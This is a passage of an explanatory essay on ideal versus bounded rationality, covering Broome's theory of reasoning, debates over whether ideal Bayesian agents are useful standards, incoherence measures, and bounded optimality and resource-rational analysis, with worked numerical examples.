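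For Broome, rationality is a state of the mind in which a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together properly. Reasoning is a process that may or may not lead to that state. A person reasons by consciously calling some attitudes to mind and forming a new one that seems to follow from them. For example, someone thinks, "I shall stay dry. To stay dry, I need an umbrella. So I shall take an umbrella." She is reasoning about rain and umbrellas, not about her own mind, and a child can reason this way without having the concept of a belief.

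To reason in this way, a person needs a rule that seems right to her as she uses it. She doesn't acquire one just by believing that rationality requires a certain kind of order. A student might accept on her teacher's authority that rationality requires independence and still never feel that one preference follows from another. This may partly explain why accepting an axiom didn't help Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants follow it.

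Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turned Broome's account into mathematics and worked out how far reasoning can go. Let C be the set of all the attitudes a person has at a given time. A rule of reasoning consists of a set of premises P and a conclusion c. If she has all the premises, applying the rule adds the conclusion:

$$\text{if } P \subseteq C, \quad C \text{ becomes } C \cup \{c\}$$

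She can apply as many rules as she likes, but each of them only ever adds an attitude.

Some requirements of rationality say that anyone who has certain attitudes must also have another. Dietrich and colleagues use the term *closedness requirements* for these. Transitivity is an example. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but has never compared tea with water. She can think "rather tea than coffee, rather coffee than water, so rather tea than water", and the missing preference is in place. Dietrich and colleagues proved that whatever one thinks rationality requires, some set of rules can satisfy all of its closedness requirements without ever making a consistent person inconsistent. (The set in their proof has a separate rule for every requirement, which is far too many for a human memory. A person could manage with fewer rules by reasoning in more steps.)

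*Consistency requirements* forbid having certain attitudes together. Suppose the woman believes that the library closes at five on Fridays and, since reading a notice, also believes that it doesn't. Reasoning alone can never satisfy a requirement of this kind, because every rule she applies leaves her existing attitudes in place and at most adds a new one. She might conclude that she ought to stop believing that the library closes at five, but this would only add a third belief to the two that contradict each other.

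*Completeness requirements* require a person to have at least one of several attitudes. The ordering axiom, for instance, requires her to prefer Rome to Oslo, prefer Oslo to Rome or be indifferent between them. If she has never compared the two, the rule "always prefer Rome to Oslo" would fill the gap. But if she already prefers Oslo to Paris and Paris to Rome, the new preference makes her preferences circular. The rule can't make an exception for such cases, because it can't depend on a conflicting preference being absent. Dietrich and colleagues proved that every set of rules that fills such gaps can create such conflicts, provided that each attitude that could fill the gap would conflict with attitudes a person could consistently hold.

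The same difficulty arises with intentions. In an old story, a donkey called Buridan's ass stands halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Broome thinks that a reasoner in this position is free to follow either a rule that leads to the left bale or one that leads to the right. Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing in reasoning prevents the donkey from following both rules. It would then intend to go left and also intend to go right, and no further reasoning could remove either intention.

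### How an attitude goes away

These negative results depend on Broome's view that reasoning can neither start from the absence of an attitude nor end in one. He argues that conscious reasoning works on what a person has in mind, and an attitude she lacks gives her nothing to work on. A critic can answer that the woman stops believing the old closing time as soon as she reads the library's notice, and that most people would call this reasoning. Formal theories of *belief revision*, which describe how beliefs should change in response to new information, allow that information to remove old beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues agree that reasoning can satisfy all three kinds of requirement if it can start from absences and end in them.

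This disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning", but there is also a real difference between drawing a conclusion, which a person can set out to do, and ceasing to believe or want something, which has to happen to her. Broome thinks that automatic processes normally prevent us from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways in which reasoning could set off such a process. It might undermine the grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude fades. It might also produce a conscious attitude that displaces an unconscious one, or that stops the old attitude from being renewed, as when someone who comes to believe that it is sunny no longer thinks about rain.

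In their paper on Savage, Dietrich and colleagues argue that he began to change his mind when he looked at the lottery tickets and found that he preferred the certain sum if the winning ticket was between 1 and 11, and was indifferent if it was any other. He could then reason to a new preference for the 11% chance of the smaller prize. But he still had his old preference for the 10% chance of the larger one, so for a moment his preferences conflicted even more than before. On their account, he didn't reason the old preference away. Savage wrote elsewhere that when he looks at three preferences that run in a circle, he finds that one of them "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

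### What the axioms leave open

According to Dietrich and colleagues, Savage's old preference disappeared, and not the new one, because he approved of looking at the problem in terms of tickets, which is how his own theory describes gambles. It can't have been because he reached the new preference by reasoning, since one of his premises was that he would rather have the certain sum than ten chances in eleven of a larger one, and that was as much a gut feeling as the preference he gave up. Someone who thinks more naturally in overall probabilities might follow every step of his argument and lose the new preference instead. She might also accept his conclusion but return to her first choice as soon as she sees the percentages again.

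Savage could have satisfied independence in another way. Someone who looks at the tickets may decide that she prefers ten chances in eleven of $5 million to a certain million. She should then keep the 10% chance of $5 million and give up the certain million, the opposite of what Savage did. Either change satisfies the axioms. The axioms also give her no reason to keep independence rather than her original choices, because a person who gives up independence no longer has a conflict with it. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study became much more consistent but showed no sign of becoming more or less cautious on average, although the estimates were imprecise.

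Choices that run in a circle also don't reveal which choice was the mistake. If someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, reversing any one of the three choices gives a consistent ranking, so an adviser can't tell from the circle alone which one to correct. Dietrich and colleagues raise this as a problem for economists who propose to steer people towards what they would choose if they made no errors. When Savage first answered Allais, he had read the probabilities and prizes correctly and had no lapse of self-control, so an economist would find no ordinary mistake behind the preference he later gave up. Even in the car radio case, either choice might be the wrong one. The man may care too little about $93.85 when he is spending thousands, or too much about it when he is buying only a radio.

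Beliefs can conflict in the same way, but facts often help resolve those conflicts. The statistics student could have kept her answer of 90% and made her beliefs coherent by supposing that one person in three has the disease, since Bayes' rule then gives exactly 90%. Her teacher could rule this out because the figure given in the problem was one in a hundred. No such figure could have helped Savage decide which of his preferences to keep.

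## Is the ideal agent a useful standard for reasoners who cannot match it?

The statistics student's teacher can mark an answer of 90% wrong and an answer of 15% right, and with practice the student can learn to answer such problems as the ideal agent would. But no amount of practice will let her check all her beliefs for contradictions or name a remote digit of pi on demand, and an ideal agent does both. It isn't obvious that anyone should judge her by a standard she cannot meet.

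### What people ought to believe and what they can believe

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces an objection to ideal agents with an example. A ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, and Beth is standing nearby. She ought to phone for help, but hardly anyone would say she ought to lift the truck, because she can't. Philosophers call the principle behind this judgment "ought implies can". If it holds for reasoning as well as for physical action, people have no duty to be logically omniscient.

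Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that the principle fails for beliefs. A mother may have seen overwhelming evidence that her son committed a crime but be psychologically unable to accept it. Most people would say that she still ought to believe he is guilty. Feldman and Conee add that some teachers set a standard for an A that most of their students can't reach. According to the encyclopedia, though, "can" is ambiguous here. A teacher may reasonably ask for work that only a few students could produce, but not for a proof that 0 equals 1. And the mother could presumably weigh the same evidence correctly if the accused were a stranger. These examples show that a standard can exceed what one person is able to do, but it's less clear that it can exceed what anybody can do.

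Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate a standard for grading answers from a rule for deciding what to do next, which is roughly the difference between a normative and a prescriptive theory. Savage's bettor does poorly by the standard because she spreads her probability over all ten possible values of a digit of pi, but no sensible rule would require her to spend more on working out the digit than she could win. Our intuitions about Beth and the mother may differ because Beth's case is about what to do next, while the mother's is about how to grade an answer.

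Comparing the student with an ideal agent that has the same evidence shows how well she used that evidence, regardless of luck. If grades needn't respect people's abilities, we could instead grade beliefs by whether they are true, but then 90% would be a better answer than 15% for every patient who turned out to have the disease, even if the evidence supported 15%.

Cherniak, whose minimal agent makes some useful inferences and misses others, also has a stricter standard for how people ought to reason. It requires an inference only if it is sound, feasible for the person and apparently useful given what she believes and wants. The feasibility requirement excludes inferences that are too hard for her. When Cherniak wrote, many mathematicians wanted to know whether the axioms of arithmetic imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but nobody had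 found out. He saw no reason to deny that these mathematicians believed the axioms. The usefulness requirement excludes most of the easy inferences too. From any belief p, a person could deduce "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on without end, while neglecting basic needs such as eating.

What is feasible also depends on memory. Suppose a man knows that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and knows that he is playing it. If he has both facts in mind, he has little excuse for failing to conclude that his landlord will be angry. Missing that conclusion is a smaller failure if he never thinks of the two facts together.

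Anthony Appiah worried that Cherniak's conditions are too weak. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who removed a few contradictions from her beliefs, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy the minimal condition on consistency. Cherniak could answer that this condition only separates creatures that have beliefs from those that don't. His stricter standard requires every feasible and useful inference, and she would fail it if a contradiction mattered on any other day.

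### Carr's library and Thorstad's train

Jennifer Carr defends the ideal in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) but does not accept that it competes with standards like Cherniak's. In her example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. It is 5:40 and Kerry is an hour away, so given her situation, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both come from the same library rules. The second describes the best option Kerry has left if we hold her distance from the library fixed.

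Rules for belief can work the same way. A person ought never to lose any of her evidence, but if she has forgotten some, she ought to believe what the rest supports. Carr proposes that ideal and bounded standards rank possible states of mind in the same order and differ only in which human limitations they hold fixed. On this view, the ideal applies to people even though they always fall short of it, just as the library's deadline applied to Kerry.

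Carr then argues that everything in the ranking below the top is partly a matter of convention. If a man read the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately concluded that every whole number is the sum of four squares, we would call it a lucky guess. Yet the conclusion does follow, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770, and an ideal agent would draw it at once. Carr takes her explanation from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. People criticise each other's reasoning so that they can trust what others tell them, which only works if they agree on a small set of steps that everyone can check, though a different set might have worked just as well.

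Carr finds the same arbitrariness in the limitations we excuse. We forgive slow calculation and limited memory, but not overconfidence or wishful thinking, though all of these are nearly universal and people can reduce any of them with effort. Amartya Sen objected to ideal theories of justice by pointing out that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that we can learn what makes reasoning good only from the top of the ranking, because convention plays no part there. This is a good reason for philosophers to study ideal agents, but it doesn't give people much reason to think about them when they only need to compare two ways of reasoning.

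Thorstad gives the best-developed answer to Carr in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*. He thinks a long calculation might be irrational even for someone able to do it, just as it might be irrational for someone strong enough to walk from Oxford to London to do so when she could save time and energy by taking the train. He is inclined to believe that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes account of people's limits, though his argument also allows for a separate, ideal kind. He sees no need for convention, since we could require people to reason in whatever way makes their own beliefs most accurate, given their limits.

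To decide which limits count, Thorstad borrows the idea of *cognitive architecture* from cognitive science. A mind's architecture is the part that stays the same over time and across tasks, such as the capacity of working memory. He proposes to hold only the architecture fixed. A reasoner can then be excused for calculating slowly but not for being overconfident, because the same architecture can produce more modest beliefs.

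By this test, the statistics student had no excuse for answering 90% before the lesson, because the lesson didn't change her architecture. The same is true of a physician in 1600, which is awkward because he had the same architecture but lived a century and a half before anyone published Bayes' rule. Thorstad can answer that time and effort count as well as abilities, and that inventing probability theory during a consultation would have taken the physician far too much of both. But then what people ought to do depends on what others have already taught them. When someone learns a method, she can reason in ways that used to take her too much time and effort, although her architecture hasn't changed.

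Thorstad also separates the rationality of a belief from the rationality of the process that led to it. Suppose a distant tree is 70% likely to be a pine and otherwise a birch. An ideal agent that had to name it would always say "pine", but people in such situations often say "pine" about 70% of the time. They would do this if they recalled a single similar tree and gave its name. When time is short, relying on one memory may be the best method available, even though it often gives a worse answer than the ideal agent's. We can criticize the answer and still approve of the method, as with Savage's bettor.

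Robert Pasnau, in *Epistemology Idealized* (2013), starts from a more modest ideal, the best state that human beings might hope to achieve, and then considers how we fall short of it. Thorstad doubts that this approach helps with the tree example. A person could go through nearly everything she remembers about pines and birches, so recalling one tree is about as far from the human ideal as she could get. Recalling one tree can still be the right method, but to see why, we have to consider the time and effort that recalling more would take.

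*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies to *Why Ideal Epistemology?* and reverses its reasoning. It argues that ideal theory can't provide robust norms by itself, because someone has to confirm that its central results also hold outside the idealised setting. One claim that needs checking is that a person who can't reach the ideal does better by getting closer to it.

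### Two errors that partly cancel

Suppose one person in a hundred has some condition, and a positive test is ten times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. The number ten is the test's *likelihood ratio*. With it we can write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A positive result raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

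Suppose a man makes two mistakes. He ignores the base rate and starts from even odds, and he trusts the test so little that he treats its ratio as 1.5. He arrives at odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. The table shows what happens if he corrects one mistake or both.

| What he corrects | Odds before the test | Likelihood ratio | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
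| Only the ratio | 1 to 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Only the base rate | 1 to 99 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Both | 1 to 99 | 10 | 9% |

Either correction makes him more like an ideal agent in one respect. But if he corrects only the ratio, his answer moves from 60% to 91%, further from the right one. Ignoring the base rate makes his odds 99 times too high, and distrusting the test had partly offset that error by making them nearly seven times too low.

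Correcting the larger mistake first works here, but it wouldn't if one person in ten had the condition. The right answer would then be 53%, and the man, who ignores base rates, would still say 60%. Correcting only the ratio would again take him to 91%, and correcting only the base rate would take him down to 14%, so he would be closer to the right answer if he left both mistakes alone.

People do make the second kind of mistake. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people often revise their probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires. A teacher who teaches her students not to neglect base rates should therefore check whether they give the test too little weight.

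Being closer to the right probability doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Suppose treatment for the rarer condition is worthwhile whenever the chance of having it is above 5%. The right probability is 9%, so the patient should be treated. The man who says 60% would treat the patient. After learning about base rates, he says 1.5%, which is much closer to 9%, but he would no longer treat the patient.

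Economics has a similar result, the *theory of the second best*, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, satisfying more of the others may make things worse.

### Measuring incoherence

When the man with the medical test obeyed more of the ideal agent's rules, he ended up further from its answer. We could avoid this problem by ranking people's beliefs by their distance from the ideal agent's. Carr attributes a ranking of this kind to the philosopher Julia Staffel. One person's probabilities are better than another's if all of them are at least as close to the ideal and some are closer. This correctly ranks 60% above 91%, but the man can't use it, because he would have to know that the answer was 9% to measure his distance from it.

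He can more easily find out whether his beliefs conflict. Staffel and Glauber De Bona have studied what people gain by reducing such conflicts without removing them all. Suppose a woman thinks that rain tomorrow is 80% likely and a dry day 40% likely. These probabilities add up to 120%. If she buys bets at prices she thinks fair, she will pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 40p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. She will spend £1.20 and collect £1, losing 20p whatever the weather.

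The nearest pair of probabilities that adds up to 100% is 70% and 30%. The table shows her moving towards that pair, and the last row shows another way to become coherent. Her error is the sum of the squared gaps between her two probabilities and the truth.

| Rain | Dry | Certain loss | Error if it rains | Error if it's dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 20p | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 35% | 10p | 0.185 | 0.985 |
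| 70% | 30% | None | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 60% | 40% | None | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Going halfway to coherence halves her certain loss and makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that, for suitable measures of incoherence and inaccuracy, some ways of becoming less incoherent improve accuracy whatever turns out to be true. With squared errors, moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent probabilities always does this. In *Why be (approximately) coherent?* (2018), they connect this gain in accuracy with smaller betting losses. The ideal is therefore useful even to someone who can't become fully coherent, because they can get part of the benefit by moving towards it in the right way.

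The direction matters because becoming coherent doesn't guarantee becoming more accurate, as the last row shows. If the woman lowers her probability of rain to 60% and leaves the other alone, she is coherent and nobody can exploit her. But if it rains, her error is 0.32 instead of 0.20.

The guaranteed gain is also small, since adopting the nearest coherent probabilities reduces her error by only 0.02. She would probably gain more by checking a weather forecast. The guarantee covers her beliefs as a group, not each one. If it rains, lowering 80% to 70% makes that belief less accurate, but the improvement in the other outweighs this. With two beliefs, she can find the nearest coherent pair by subtracting ten points from each, but with hundreds of related beliefs, finding the nearest coherent set is at least as hard as checking them all for contradictions.

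Abram Demski, who with Garrabrant contrasted Alexei with Emmy, has raised both of these difficulties about imitating an ideal agent. We usually can't compute what it would do, so we can't tell how close we are to doing it. And copying one part of its behaviour without the rest may leave us worse off. He compares such copying to "cargo-culting", imitating the outward behaviour of someone more capable without whatever makes it effective.

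Demski notices that people often seem to know which side of a conflict to correct. Someone who realises that she has neglected a base rate will revise her estimate to include it, rather than decide that the disease must be more common than the records show. Someone who puts the chance of a late train at 20%, then lists the possible causes and finds that they add up to 30%, will usually trust the 30%.

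He points out that we have no general theory of when or why such corrections are right. The second correction isn't always right. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people tend to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than they give the whole, so the error may be in the probabilities given to the listed parts. Demski would prefer a standard that limited agents can fully satisfy, defined by how they learn.

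### Blockhead and Alice

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that ideal agents don't think. If he is right, even a reliable way of approaching the ideal would tell us little about thinking. *Strong Bayesianism* is the view that Bayesian reasoning is the one correct way to draw conclusions from evidence, and that all other good reasoning works because it approximates Bayesian reasoning. Ngo does not object to Bayesian methods in statistics.

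Ngo asks us to imagine a version of Blockhead, the machine that looks up its replies, whose table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs it could receive in the next million years. The table would not fit in the universe, but if it existed, Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal agent. Studying Blockhead still wouldn't show us how intelligent beings think, because it only looks things up. Ngo argues more generally that an "idealised version" of a process can give all the right results and be a completely different kind of process.

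He thinks this is true of the ideal Bayesian agent. Its hypotheses are complete descriptions of possible universes, and to learn from a test result, it has to work out how each universe develops up to the moment the result arrives. People can't do this. They have to decide which possibilities are worth considering and when to stop, problems that an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't have. Ngo concludes that, by default, we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from an operation that matches it only when resources are infinite.

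A difference between the two cases weakens the argument. Blockhead's table would contain the answer to the student's disease problem, but nothing in the table would explain it. Bayes' rule shows why the answer is so low and how much it would rise if the disease were more common. The teacher could use the rule to explain the student's mistake, even though neither of them could run an ideal agent.

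Ngo's second argument is a dialogue in which Alice tries to follow Bob's advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian:

- An ideal Bayesian has already taken account of all its old evidence, so Alice proposes never to change her mind about anything because of what she has already seen.
- It considers every hypothesis, so she offers to spend her time on evil demons and the possibility that she lives in a simulation.
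- Its probabilities are perfectly precise, so she wants to calculate hers to as many digits as she can.
- It gains nothing by making predictions in advance, since it can update just as well afterwards, so she suggests that she stop testing her ideas that way.

Bob rejects every proposal and is left recommending that Alice revise her beliefs often, treat them as probabilities and start from base rates. Alice points out that non-Bayesian statisticians care about base rates too. Ngo accepts most of Bob's final advice but thinks each piece should be judged on its own merits, because deriving it from an ideal agent makes it look more objective than it is.

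Alice is copying single parts of an ideal agent's behaviour, which Demski warned against. A Bayesian could fairly object that nobody recommends this. But to explain why Alice *should* make predictions in advance, Bob has to say that people reinterpret evidence to suit what they already think. He knows this from psychology, because an ideal agent has no such weakness. He can't use the theory of ideal agents to work out which parts of an ideal agent's behaviour Alice can safely imitate.

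### Engines, spelling and used cars

Several readers of *Against strong bayesianism* defended the ideal in their comments. One compared it to the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that no real engine can outperform. The Carnot equations don't improve a car's engine by themselves, but an engineer can use them to calculate how much improvement is possible. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work, so one that already converts 45% has little room to improve.

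The same reader pointed out that knowing optics doesn't sharpen anyone's eyesight, but it lets a person work out that a line that looks bent is straight. This fits the statistics student well, because a positive test may go on feeling like 90% to her for years, but she now knows to correct the feeling. The comparison with the engine is less apt, because an engineer needs only two temperatures to calculate Carnot's limit, but for most questions people care about, nobody can calculate how well an ideal agent would do.

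Another reader described repairing part of a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The code was spread over many files, and nobody there still knew that it was meant to combine a prior with evidence. Once the reader realised this, two exponents in the calculation looked suspicious because they differed for no good reason. The company had been testing the program partly on the same data it used to set the exponents, and fixing this made the checker work considerably better. A third reader, a data journalist for a decade, said that explicit Bayesian calculation was very rarely useful for finding out what had happened. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the ideal helps most where someone has already defined the quantities involved.

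Economists and game theorists use ideal agents differently, as useful fictions for predicting what people will do, without suggesting that anyone should imitate them. Suppose a warranty costs the seller of a sound used car £100 on average and the seller of a faulty one £1,500, and buyers pay £800 more for a car with a warranty. A seller who maximises expected income will offer a warranty if her car is sound, gaining £700, but not if it is faulty, because she would lose £700. Buyers are therefore right to treat the warranty as evidence that the car is sound. Economists call this *costly signalling*.

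Real sellers don't calculate expected values, but the prediction still holds because the thinking that the model leaves out is easy. Sellers only need to see that a warranty costs little on a good car and too much on a bad one. Playing chess consists almost entirely of the thinking that the model leaves out, and the model predicts that the players will agree on the result before the first move. Cherniak made a similar point about economists who compare their perfectly rational agent with the ideal gas of physics. He thought that for hard deductive problems the agent was more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off.

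Ngo agrees that ideas such as signalling are useful but doubts that we need perfect agents to express them. He compares someone who says she wouldn't know how to begin without Bayesian tools to the man who looks for his keys under the streetlamp because the light is better there. This criticism seems unfair when applied to the used-car model, which makes a definite prediction that could turn out false. It applies better to models whose agents would have to do a great deal of thinking to behave as predicted.

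### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

Ngo has a more basic doubt about whether perfect rationality means anything. Ngo uses the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief that rationality is more like momentum than like fitness in biology. Physicists define momentum exactly, as mass times velocity. Biologists need the concept of fitness but can't write a simple formula for it, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality tend to think that there is one ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no harm.

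A friend of Ngo's once said that accepting a contradiction in one's moral preferences was like accepting that 51 is prime, when it is 3 times 17. Ngo replied that morality is more like taste in food. Someone may want her tastes to be consistent, but if the tastes are strong enough, she may ignore that wish. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did something like this when they accepted the independence axiom, saw that their choices violated it, and changed neither.

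Demski surprised Ngo by agreeing that rationality is closer to fitness. But Demski didn't think this mattered much, since the theory of evolution was worth having even though fitness is hard to define precisely. Ngo then clarified that even with a complete theory of evolution, "perfect fitness" makes no sense, because there is no fittest possible organism. Likewise, we may be able to say that one person reasons better than another even if there is no such thing as perfect reasoning. If so, theorists are wrong to start with a perfect agent and gradually make it more realistic.

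Demski partly accepted this too. He said his field had inherited the perfect agent from decision theory and was trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. Ngo doubted that this approach would get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski answered that the starting point was already fairly useful, since multiplying probabilities by values helps people with many gambles, and probability is useful in statistics and everyday thinking.

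How well defined the ideal is seems to depend on the problem. For the medical test, it is completely well defined, because the base rate and the likelihood ratio allow only one answer, 9%. An agent like AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world, so its best action depends on the choice of prior. Nobody has found a neutral way to choose one, so two ideal agents could hold different beliefs before seeing any evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that ideal agents may be like ideal marathon runners, in that for any runner we can imagine a faster one.

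## Can rationality be defined as running the best program a limited machine allows?

One family of theories takes a mind's limits as given and defines rationality as the best way to think within them. Similarly, a particular marathon runner has a best time that her body allows and some way of pacing herself that would achieve it, even though we can always imagine a faster runner.

The statistician I. J. Good took an early step towards such a definition in 1971. He called the ideal agent's rationality "type I" and introduced "type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. A type II agent wouldn't work out Savage's digit of pi if the effort outweighed the expected gain.

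Good applied the idea to chess. A chess program looks ahead by examining possible continuations one at a time, and it can't examine them all before its time runs out. A type II agent would examine exactly those that lead it to the best move it could find in the time. But working out which continuations those are can take longer than examining them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces this difficulty to treating each decision separately. If the agent considers only the current move, it can't justify examining anything but the best selection of continuations. A crude rule for selecting them, such as "look at captures first", makes sense because it takes almost no time to apply and works well over thousands of moves. The paper therefore proposes judging the program that generates all of an agent's thinking by how well it performs across every situation the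 agent might meet.

### The best program for a given machine

Suppose a machine M can run any program in a set L_M. It will find itself in one of several environments, and environment E has probability p(E). Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. Russell and Subramanian call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} \sum_E p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

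This is the program with the highest expected utility among those that the machine can run.

The ideal agent, by contrast, behaves in the best possible way, even if no program could produce that behaviour in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the perfect move given enough time, but its clock would run out during the first search and it would lose. This counts as a loss under the formula because the world carries on while the program runs. An essay published by Edge notes that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is no use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

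A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, although that number has about twenty million digits. At least one of them must play tournament chess on that machine as well as any other. The machine can therefore always meet the standard of running the best program, but it can't always meet the ideal agent's standard. Nobody knows which program is best, and Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" the answer.

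The definition does not require the best program to contain probabilities or utilities. The utilities belong to whoever is assessing the agent, and a few reflexes could be bounded-optimal for a simple enough creature.

Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Ideal players who know that they will play exactly 100 rounds cheat from the start. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In 1985 Abraham Neyman proved that players with limited memory can cooperate almost throughout. In the simplest case, a player with fewer than 100 internal states can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to cheat. Two limited players may therefore do better than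 two ideal ones.

### Quick answers, slow answers and a mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian could prove which program was best only in simple settings, where an agent uses a fixed list of methods to solve a series of unrelated problems. Suppose a quick method is right 80% of the time and takes one second, and a slow one is right 95% of the time and takes four. The agent earns 100 points for a right answer and loses c points for every second it takes. A method that is right with probability q and takes t seconds earns 100q − ct points on average.

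| Cost of a second | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 77 | 83 |
| 5 points | 75 | 75 |
| 6 points | 74 | 71 |

The slow method earns 15 more points for accuracy than the quick one but takes three seconds longer, so the two tie when the penalty for time is 5 points per second. Russell and Subramanian proved that when the penalty is the same for every second, the best program runs only the method with the highest value. Running the quick method first would only delay the slow one by a second.

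If there is no penalty for using time before a known deadline, the best program runs the most accurate method that will finish. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent gives the best answer it has when the deadline arrives. The quick method finishes before the deadline 90% of the time, so running it alone averages 72 points. The slow method finishes 60% of the time and averages 57. Running the quick method and then the slow one averages 79.5, because the agent has an answer ready 90% of the time and has the better answer half the time.

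Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences on a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. The machine has 40 neural networks to choose from. A network that runs for t units of time reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one unit and 99% for five. Letters arrive at random intervals, and if a new one arrives before any network has finished, the machine has to reject the current letter.

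The best program runs several networks in order, from quick and rough to slow and accurate. At the arrival rate that suited the machine best, about six letters a minute, it performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the intervals between letters varied more, because a machine that relies on one slow network has no result if the next letter arrives before the network finishes. Russell and Subramanian suggest that limited agents in unpredictable surroundings should have a range of default responses of varying sophistication.

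### Allowing for a faster machine

The best program can change with small details of the machine. With a penalty of 6 points per second, the quick method scores higher than the slow one, but a machine just over 20% faster would reverse the order. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare sorting methods, so they ignore constant factors and look at how the time grows as the list gets longer.

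Russell and Subramanian relaxed their own definition in the same way. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program has *asymptotic bounded optimality* if there is some number k such that, for every rival program l′ and every large enough n,

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

where kM is a machine k times as fast. The program may fall short of the best on its own machine, as long as a fixed increase in speed would make up the difference on all sufficiently complex problems.

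With this looser standard, they could construct one program that qualifies under any kind of time pressure they considered, as long as something signals it to stop. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. If it is interrupted after 14 seconds, it has finished the first three runs, which took seven seconds, and gives the answer from the four-second program. Because each run is twice as long as the one before, the last finished run always had more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, this program therefore does at least as well as one designed for the exact deadline does on the original machine.

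A designer who can buy a faster computer may be content with that, but a person can't buy a faster brain. If she loses 6 points for each second she takes, always using the slow method would earn 89 points with a brain four times as fast. With her own brain it earns 71, less than the quick method.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to people under the name *resource rationality*. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as reasoning and deciding with the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give a formula for the best strategy, or heuristic, that a person with brain B can use in environment E when she starts from situation s₀:

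$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h, s_0, B, E] \Big)$$

H_B is the set of heuristics that her brain can carry out. The formula subtracts the expected cost of the thinking from the expected utility of the decision that a heuristic leads to. That cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t_h), how much of her mental capacity it occupies (ρ) and how valuable that capacity would be for other purposes (λ). Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the same idea more briefly as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where π is the program. The choice between the quick and slow methods is a simple case of this idea.

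If we could list everything else a person might do with her attention, we wouldn't need a separate penalty for thinking, because the best overall plan would already account for what she gives up by thinking. But as Icard points out, people can use a minute or a unit of energy for almost anything, so theorists assign a penalty to using it instead.

A researcher using this approach starts with a task and its goal, assumes which mental operations people have and how much time and effort each one takes, and derives the best strategy. She then compares it with what people do and revises her assumptions if they don't match. Lieder and Griffiths apply the approach to anchoring. On their account, people start their estimate at an irrelevant number, adjust it step by step, and stop when the extra accuracy from another step isn't worth the time and effort.

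Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) applied similar reasoning to mental simulations. They found that a person would usually earn the most over a series of decisions by running very few simulations for each. For a tower of blocks with a 70% chance of falling, running three simulations instead of one raises a person's accuracy only from 58% to 61%. A person with many such towers to judge should run three only if acting on each judgement takes over 33 times as long as a simulation. Otherwise, she will judge more towers correctly per minute by running one simulation and moving on.

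### Do people's strategies fit the costs?

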